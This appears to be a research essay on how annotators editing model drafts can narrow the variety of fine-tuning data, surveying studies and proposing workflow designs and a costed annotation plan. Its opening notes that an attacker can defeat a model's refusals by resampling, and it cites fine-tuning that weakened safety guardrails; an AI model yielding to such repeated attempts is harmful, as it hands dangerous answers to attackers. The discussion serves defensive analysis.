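For a question with one correct answer, variation in content between samples mostly means error. Variation is also a risk when a model should refuse, because an attacker benefits from repeated sampling just as a problem-solving system does. If the model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer, assuming independent attempts. If it refuses 99.9% of the time, the chance is 2%.

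Varied human demonstrations don't guarantee a good or safe assistant. Schaffelder found that fine-tuning on human answers badly weakened models' safety guardrails and lowered their output quality. Fine-tuning on model-written answers also removed guardrails but preserved quality. The human answers came from a single general-purpose dataset, so answers written by careful experts might give a different result. Model drafts can also improve a dataset's coverage, as WANLI's gains over crowd-written data show.

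People often like texts written with a model's help, as the creativity ratings of admissions essays suggest. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that professional writers preferred drafts edited by other writers to drafts edited by a model, and ranked unedited drafts last. These judgements are good evidence that editing improves individual texts, but not that it keeps a collection of texts varied.

Average ratings can also hide differences in taste. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements for each item. Scores from reward models and AI judges matched those judgements less well when annotators had different preferences, even among answers of similar overall quality. A developer who uses such a judge to select demonstrations could discard answers that a minority of users would have liked best.

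### Training in a model's own style

Model-written demonstrations may also do less damage than human-written ones to what a model already knows. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, fine-tuned two models on answers that either people or stronger models had written to the same questions. Each training set had at most about 1,000 examples. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, after training on either mathematics or commonsense questions.

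| Model and training questions | Before training | Human answers | GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 41.3% | 43.4% | 59.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, mathematics | 35.0% | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| Mistral 7B, commonsense | 41.3% | 25.8% | 46.2% |
| Llama 2 13B, commonsense | 35.0% | 13.2% | 37.9% |

Llama 2 lost more than half of its accuracy in mathematics after training on human answers to commonsense questions, but none after training on GPT-4's answers. Ren and colleagues attribute much of the difference to familiarity, because Llama 2 and Mistral both predicted text by other language models more easily than human answers. Extra detail doesn't seem to explain the difference. Mistral reached 50.6% accuracy after training on human mathematics solutions that GPT-4 had expanded step by step, which was lower than after training on GPT-4's own shorter answers.

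Models trained on GPT-4's answers may have scored higher because GPT-4 explains mathematics better than the human answer key. Mistral, however, scored higher on GSM8K after training on human answers to programming problems (36.3%) than after training on GPT-4's (31.3%). The tests allowed only one attempt per question, so they can't show whether the models lost variety.

*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) tests a method that ignores parts of a demonstration where the model is very uncertain or where the text departs sharply from what the model would write. The method generally improved both single-attempt accuracy and success within 32 attempts, and it gave later reinforcement learning a better starting point. Training on text that is familiar to the model therefore doesn't have to reduce useful variety, and the parts of a handwritten answer that are least like the model's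 own writing may not be the most valuable.

Making human text more model-like doesn't always help much. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) had language models revise human-written solutions to make their reasoning more explicit. Accuracy after fine-tuning improved slightly, but only to the level of a baseline that did not use extended reasoning.

Familiar demonstrations might also reduce invented facts. An expert may include details that the model never learned in pre-training, and imitating such answers could teach it to state things confidently without having learned them. Drafts are more likely to stay within what the model has already learned. But they can also contain invented facts, and Ren and colleagues' reasoning tests don't show which effect is larger.

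### What later training leaves in place

Edited demonstrations can harm a finished assistant only if their effects last through the rest of post-training. Olmo 3's two equally narrow assistants suggest that these effects may not last for open-ended answers. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in earlier studies, preference-based reinforcement learning consistently reduced variety in wording, syntax, meaning and concepts.

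In mathematics, by contrast, the differences between fine-tuning methods in *PriFT* were still visible after reinforcement learning. So editing out alternative solutions to mathematics problems may do more lasting harm than editing poems into similar forms, even if the loss is easier to notice in the poems.

The table below concerns the effects of a narrower assistant, whatever made it narrow. No study has yet traced these effects to edited demonstrations.

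| Task | Assessment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics with many attempts | Harm shown | SFT methods that kept more variety led to more solved problems, though they also improved accuracy |
| Tasks that agents carry out in steps | Harm shown in small simulations | Agents with several successful strategies solved more tasks and recovered better |
| Stories, slogans and brainstorming | Harm plausible | Users' work becomes more alike, but the cost to them is mostly unmeasured |
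| Personal letters and speeches | Harm plausible | The model's style survives editing, but writers are often satisfied |
| Advice and plans | Harm plausible | Sameness matters when people compete or have different needs |
| Contested questions | Harm plausible | Viewpoints may disappear, but one answer can present several |
| Questions with one correct answer | Narrowing useful | Different answers are mostly errors |
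| Refusals of dangerous requests | Narrowing useful | A single lapse can be enough for an attacker |

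## Workflow designs that keep drafts from narrowing the data

A developer can protect variety before the model writes a draft, while a person edits it, when the edited answer enters the dataset, or during training. This section uses the request for a poem about the first ten elements as the example at each step. Researchers tested most of these designs on paraphrases, classification data or short stories, and few on assistant demonstrations. The results are therefore a better guide to which designs are worth trying than to how much each would help.

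### Varying the drafts

The simplest change is to ask the model to write as different people. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) had a model invent ten personas, such as a comedy-loving technophile from the Caribbean, and asked GPT-4o for 30 story plots from each, all adventures on other planets. The plots had an average embedding similarity of 0.87 within a persona and 0.83 across personas, compared with 0.91 when GPT-4 answered one plain request 30 times. Stories that people wrote with the personas' plots were about as varied as stories written without AI. In Doshi and Hauser's earlier experiment, which used one prompt for everybody, AI ideas made stories more alike.

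The personas may not account for all of the added variety, because each one listed its plots in a single response, where a model can avoid repeating itself. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) also found, in *BARE*, that when GPT-4o wrote school mathematics problems, personas cut the average similarity from 0.43 to 0.31, but mostly by changing incidental details. Similarly, a poem about the elements written with a pirate persona might mention ships and treasure but still be in rhymed couplets.

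Their own method takes rough drafts from a base model and has a tuned model improve each one while keeping its idea. This is much like model-seeded editing, except that the editor is a model. To test the method, they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems from each source and gave it 500 GSM8K questions.

| Source of the training problems | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Tuned Llama 3.1 70B | 17.8% |
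| Base Llama 3.1 70B | 22.4% |
| Base drafts improved by tuned Llama | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.4% |
| Base drafts improved by GPT-4o | 35.8% |

Varied but faulty drafts can evidently beat polished, uniform ones once somebody repairs them. The repairs also corrected errors, so variety doesn't explain the whole gain. Human editors would have to put in more effort, since the base model sometimes answered its own questions incorrectly. It was also the more repetitive of the two Llama models on a coding task, where it copied phrases from the examples in its prompt. In one test, simply asking GPT-4o for several emails at once produced nearly as much variety, lowering their similarity from 0.57 to 0.36, compared with 0.35 for the base model.

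Developers can also use drafts from several models. Schaffelder tested this on assistant prompts and found that it changed the trained model much less than human answers did.

### Unlikely tokens and banned words

Another way to vary drafts is to change how the model samples. Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, had GPT-3 write 5,600 or more short texts for each of eight classification tasks, such as film reviews with a positive or negative label. They raised the temperature to as much as 1.3. They also tried token suppression, which keeps a count of the tokens in the dataset so far and makes the 100 most frequent ones less likely. With f as a token's share of appearances in per cent, the adjustment to its score is

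b = −7.5 × f, but never below −7.5

and the token's odds of coming next are multiplied by e^b. A token with a 0.1% share has its odds roughly halved. At 1% or more, the odds fall by a factor of about 1,800, which must make it hard to write a normal sentence with very common words.

Suppression and high temperature both increased diversity, but they also produced more texts that didn't match their labels. Suppression caused more of these mismatches than temperature. Each technique improved the classifiers that the researchers trained on the texts, but using both was hardly better than using a high temperature alone until the researchers corrected the wrong labels. Correction raised the classifiers' accuracy by 14.4 percentage points, while discarding texts that fitted no label had no consistent benefit. Checking 180 texts and using simple classifiers to extend the corrections to the rest was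 enough to beat GPT-3's own classifications.

A model stood in for the human corrector in these tests, so the tests don't show how long the work would take people. An assistant's answer also has no label to swap. If sampling at a high temperature produces an elements poem with a striking image and the wrong symbol for beryllium, an editor has to find the error and correct it while keeping the image.

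Banning words has been tried for longer with human writers. In *Iterative Feature Mining for Constraint-Based Data Collection to Increase Data Diversity*, Larson, Zheng and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to rephrase requests to a dialogue system. After each round, they used a simple classifier to find the words most closely tied to each kind of request, and barred the next workers from using them. Workers who had to ask for the capital of Florida without the word "capital" wrote "statehouse city" and "seat of government" instead. On one dataset, banning six words raised the vocabulary from 946 words to 1,345.

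They compared this with the method in *Outlier Detection for Improved Data Quality and Diversity in Dialog Systems* (2019), which takes the most unusual paraphrases from one round and gives them to workers as the starting sentences for the next. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the purpose of a request.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Outlier test | Banned-word test |
|---|---|---|---|
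| Same starting sentences throughout | 99.3% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| Outliers as starting sentences | 98.7% | 98.4% | 80.9% |
| Banned words | 99.0% | 89.7% | 97.6% |
| Mixture of all three, same total size | 99.0% | 98.8% | 97.6% |

The mixture did so well because the two methods add different kinds of variety, which is a good reason to use more than one design. Banning words does produce some strange English. One worker who couldn't write "tires" or "change" asked when the car needed new shoes. Larson and colleagues suggest that banning two words may be enough.

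Bans are easy to apply to a model. Cegin and colleagues only added one sentence to ChatGPT's prompt. But an annotator or a model can avoid "adventure" and "balloon" and still write couplets. Larson and colleagues' procedure allows a ban on any feature, including sentence structures, so a developer could ban couplets too. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) describes a step in that direction. Its crowd workers got five to seven newly banned words per round and an optional challenge to avoid a habit of syntax or reasoning that a linguist had noticed.

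### An outline before the draft

Annotators who outline their own answer before seeing a draft make the main choices without its influence. For example, an annotator might decide on a sea shanty in which each element is a member of the crew, and the model would then draft that poem instead of its usual one.

The experiment by Li and colleagues gives the best evidence for this order. Each story went through a plan, a first draft and two rounds of comments and revision. In the mixed conditions, people filled one role and GPT-4 Turbo filled the rest. Li and colleagues measured diversity as one minus the average embedding similarity between stories written from the same prompt. All-AI stories averaged 0.19 and all-human stories 0.53.

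| Human role | Times a person took part | Diversity of final stories |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the plan | 1 | 0.36 |
| Writing the first version from an AI plan | 1 | 0.28 |
| Commenting on the AI's text | 2 | 0.21 |
| Revising the AI's text | 2 | 0.40 |

Planning produced nearly as much diversity as revising, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Planning required one human contribution per story instead of two, and a plan could be as short as 60 words. Creativity ratings fell when people revised, but this drop was also not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Comments alone had very little effect, apparently because the model seldom acted on them.

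Revision would probably add less variety in ordinary annotation. Participants were told to make the story as creative as possible, and human revisers often dropped or transformed parts of the plot, while the model mostly paraphrased and elaborated. An annotator told to fix errors has no reason to remove a plot element that works. The outline helps because its ideas come before any correcting starts. Later AI rounds still removed some of the diversity the outline had added. The evidence is also limited to about 24 stories per condition, all fiction.

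Having writers note their own ideas before using a model takes time. In *Timing Matters* (2025), 60 people listed arguments for a claim with a model's help. Half could use the model immediately, and the other half had to save three ideas of their own first. The second group took 711 seconds on average, compared with 575, but their ideas overlapped less with the model's (0.65 against 0.90 on a word-based score). They also reported a stronger sense of authorship. The variety of ideas within each person's list did not differ significantly between the groups. This is little evidence about homogenization, because several people could each have a varied list that contains the same items.

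A more radical version has the person write the text and the model edit it. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a model to rewrite real text and remove toxic content. Average overlap in word pairs between texts was 0.0037 before rewriting and 0.0038 afterwards, compared with 0.012 for model-invented conversations. A model could similarly fix the metre and chemistry in a person's rough poem about the elements. However, someone still has to write the rough poem, and the texts in the study were not assistant demonstrations.

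### Two assistants, fragments and a display of reused text

Annotators who start from the model's material could see more than one version of it. The nearest test is *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), though its assistants gave short comments on people's writing and did not supply drafts. The analysis covered 247 people, who wrote two brief essays either alone, with one assistant, or with both Claude and ChatGPT. The two assistants had contrasting roles, such as raising counterarguments and checking evidence.

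The average similarity of ideas was 0.735 for people who wrote alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The difference between one and two assistants was not quite significant (p = 0.065), and it can't be attributed to the second model because the roles changed at the same time. Essay quality was similar with one or two assistants, but more people with two felt overwhelmed or confused. An annotator comparing two complete poems would have even more to read. The poems would also need to differ in approach, because two competent poems in couplets would give the annotator no real choice.

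Showing fragments, such as a few bullet points, leaves more of the writing to the annotator. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write two short pieces about an O. Henry story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical piece and a list of points for the creative piece. Seeing the complete answer raised people's word overlap with it from 0.104 to 0.128. The bullet points had no significant effect on wording (0.082 and 0.087).

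Format and task changed together here, so the creative task itself may have encouraged people to depart from the AI's suggestions. The measure also compares each person's writing with the AI's, not with other people's, and bullet points can lead people to share an idea even when they word it differently. People given a suggestion in either format took three to five minutes longer on average than those without one, though the difference was not significant, and those given bullet points reported more effort.

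Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that shows writers how much AI text they are reusing. The writer pastes in any AI text they consulted, and bars beside the document rise or fall as the draft becomes more or less like it. Four university students tried it. One saw a bar jump after pasting a passage, and another worked to push the bars down. A third concluded from the bars that they could "rely more on it". The tool made the students more aware of their borrowing, but the study did not measure whether their texts became more diverse.

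Such a display could easily reward annotators for the wrong edits. Paraphrasing every line of the elements poem lowers its word overlap with the draft but keeps the form and jokes. The bars also compare a text with its own draft, while the concern is how closely it resembles thousands of other answers. A display showing that "62% of this month's poems are in couplets" might be more useful, if the annotator were free to start again.

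### Checks on the finished answers

Once the poem is finished, a duplicate filter like the one Meta used for Llama 3 can compare it with answers already in the dataset. The filter takes little compute, but it adds nothing new, and each answer it rejects wastes an editor's work. Filtering the drafts before anyone edits them makes more sense.

A quota of answers written from scratch adds new variety. In the invented poem example, couplets make up 70% of the edited set and 50% of the handwritten one. If a fifth of the poems are handwritten, the effective number of forms rises from 1.9 to 2.0, compared with 2.6 for a fully handwritten set. In a single dataset, then, the fraction of lost diversity that a quota recovers is about the same as the fraction of answers written from scratch. A quota matters more in a loop, where fresh human text keeps the narrowing from building up. At the speeds that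 Occhipinti and colleagues measured, a 20% quota makes the whole dataset take about a quarter longer. Some of the quota should probably go to people who don't edit drafts, in case months of editing have changed how annotators write.

To learn whether these designs preserve variety, the developer needs a control group. In a random audit, several people answer the same prompt from scratch while several others edit model drafts, and the developer compares how varied the two sets of answers are. This is expensive per prompt, but all the answers can go into the training set.

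A diversity threshold for each batch takes much less work, because software can calculate diversity for every answer. It might also catch a loss of diversity early. In Fanton and colleagues' loop, the repetition rate rose by a third between the first two rounds of edited text, so a rule that paused the work after a 25% increase would have stopped the loop after the second round. Edit effort had fallen by only 9% by then. Such a rule needs a measure of ideas as well as wording, or it would miss the kind of change seen in the admissions essays.

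### Annotation-anchored training

The last opportunity comes when a model trains on the finished dataset. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, start from the observation that demonstrations teach two things together: what to write about, and how to write it well. If z is a choice of content, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

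p(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over all the choices. R is how often the model makes each choice, and Q is how it carries that choice out. Ordinary SFT copies both from the demonstrations. Annotation-anchored training aims to take only Q from them and to keep R as it was after pre-training. It works in three steps:

1. Before pre-training, another language model labels each passage with short tags for features such as topic, location and style. The new model learns to predict the tags and then the passage.
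2. In post-training, each example consists of a prompt, tags that describe the answer, and the answer. The training loss leaves out the content of the tags, so the model gets no direct push towards the choices that are common in the demonstrations.
3. When a user sends a request, the model first samples some tags and then writes an answer to fit them. The user sees only the answer.

For the elements poem, one sample might begin with a tag for the sea and another with a tag for a kitchen, even if every demonstration poem is set in a laboratory.

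Springer and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the Tülu 3 SFT collection, whose roughly 939,000 examples are real assistant demonstrations but not edited drafts. They then asked the models for stories that began "Once upon a time". Another model labelled eight features of each story, including its main character, location and genre. The scores below are the average entropy of those labels.

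| Parameters | Base model | Standard SFT | Annotation-anchored | Annotation-anchored, no tags sampled before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 6.26 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 6.48 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 7.01 |

At the largest size, standard SFT lost 1.68 points of entropy and the new method lost 0.26, more than a sixfold reduction in the loss. At the smaller sizes, the reduction was about fourfold and twofold. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was almost the same for the two methods at 2.5 billion parameters (62.3% and 62.4%).

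In a second experiment, more relevant to edited drafts, Springer and colleagues trained models on equally large sets of stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. With standard SFT, models trained on more varied stories also wrote more varied stories. The variety of the annotation-anchored models' stories depended much less on the variety of the training set, so the method could compensate for some of the narrowness of an edited dataset.

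The method depends on tagged pre-training, so a developer can't add it at the end. Without the tags, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, not far above standard SFT. Tagging the text took three days on eight graphics processors, longer than the two days it took to pre-train the largest model, though developers can reuse the tags for larger models. The models had no preference training afterward, so it isn't known whether the gain would survive it. The method also restores the variety of web text and books, which may differ from what careful annotators would have chosen.

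### An illustrative plan for 10,000 demonstrations

The plan below is an untested illustration. It assumes that an annotator needs 20 minutes to write an answer and 9 to edit a draft, roughly the ratio that Occhipinti and colleagues measured. An outline adds 3 minutes, and reading a second draft adds 2.

| Kind of prompt and method | Answers | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer, or a refusal: edit one draft | 4,000 | 9 | 600 |
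| Open-ended: outline, then edit a draft based on it | 3,600 | 12 | 720 |
| Open-ended: edit one of two contrasting drafts | 1,200 | 11 | 220 |
| Open-ended: write from scratch | 1,200 | 20 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,940 |

Editing a single draft for every prompt would take 1,500 hours, and writing everything by hand would take about 3,330. The plan's extra 440 hours all go to open-ended prompts, where uniform answers are most likely to matter. Software randomly assigns those prompts to the three methods, so that differences between the answers reflect the method rather than the topic.

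The two contrasting drafts come from different models. A base model writes one of them, and a tuned model cleans it up. The prompts for both drafts include a persona and ban the two most overused features of the previous batch, which may be phrases or forms such as couplets. Editors may discard a draft and start again without losing pay.

For 100 of the open-ended prompts, nine people each write one answer, with three people using each method. These 900 answers count toward the total and serve as the audit. A reader who doesn't know which method was used notes each answer's form and main idea. Three answers to a prompt make three pairs, so each method yields 300 pairs. If 38% of the handwritten pairs and 54% of the outlined pairs match, as with the poems where 50% of the handwritten ones and 70% of the outlined ones are couplets, the gap is between two and four times its standard error, depending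 on how strongly pairs from the same prompt are correlated.

The work runs in ten batches of 1,000 answers, each with ten audit prompts. Ten prompts are too few to judge a batch by, so the audit results are combined across batches. Single batches are judged by scores that software can calculate for all the answers, with length and the mix of topics held constant. If repetition or embedding similarity among the outlined answers rises 25% above its level in the first batch, 100 answers in the next batch are switched from outlining to writing from scratch, which adds about 13 hours of work.

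At the end, the developer fine-tunes one copy of a base model on the 1,200 handwritten answers and another on 1,200 of the outlined ones, with lengths matched, then samples 16 answers from each model to each of a few hundred new prompts. If the two models' answers are equally good and equally varied, outlines could replace the handwritten quota in the next dataset and save 160 hours. If the model trained on outlined answers is less varied, the developer can repeat the comparison after preference training to see whether the difference persists in the assistant people will use.
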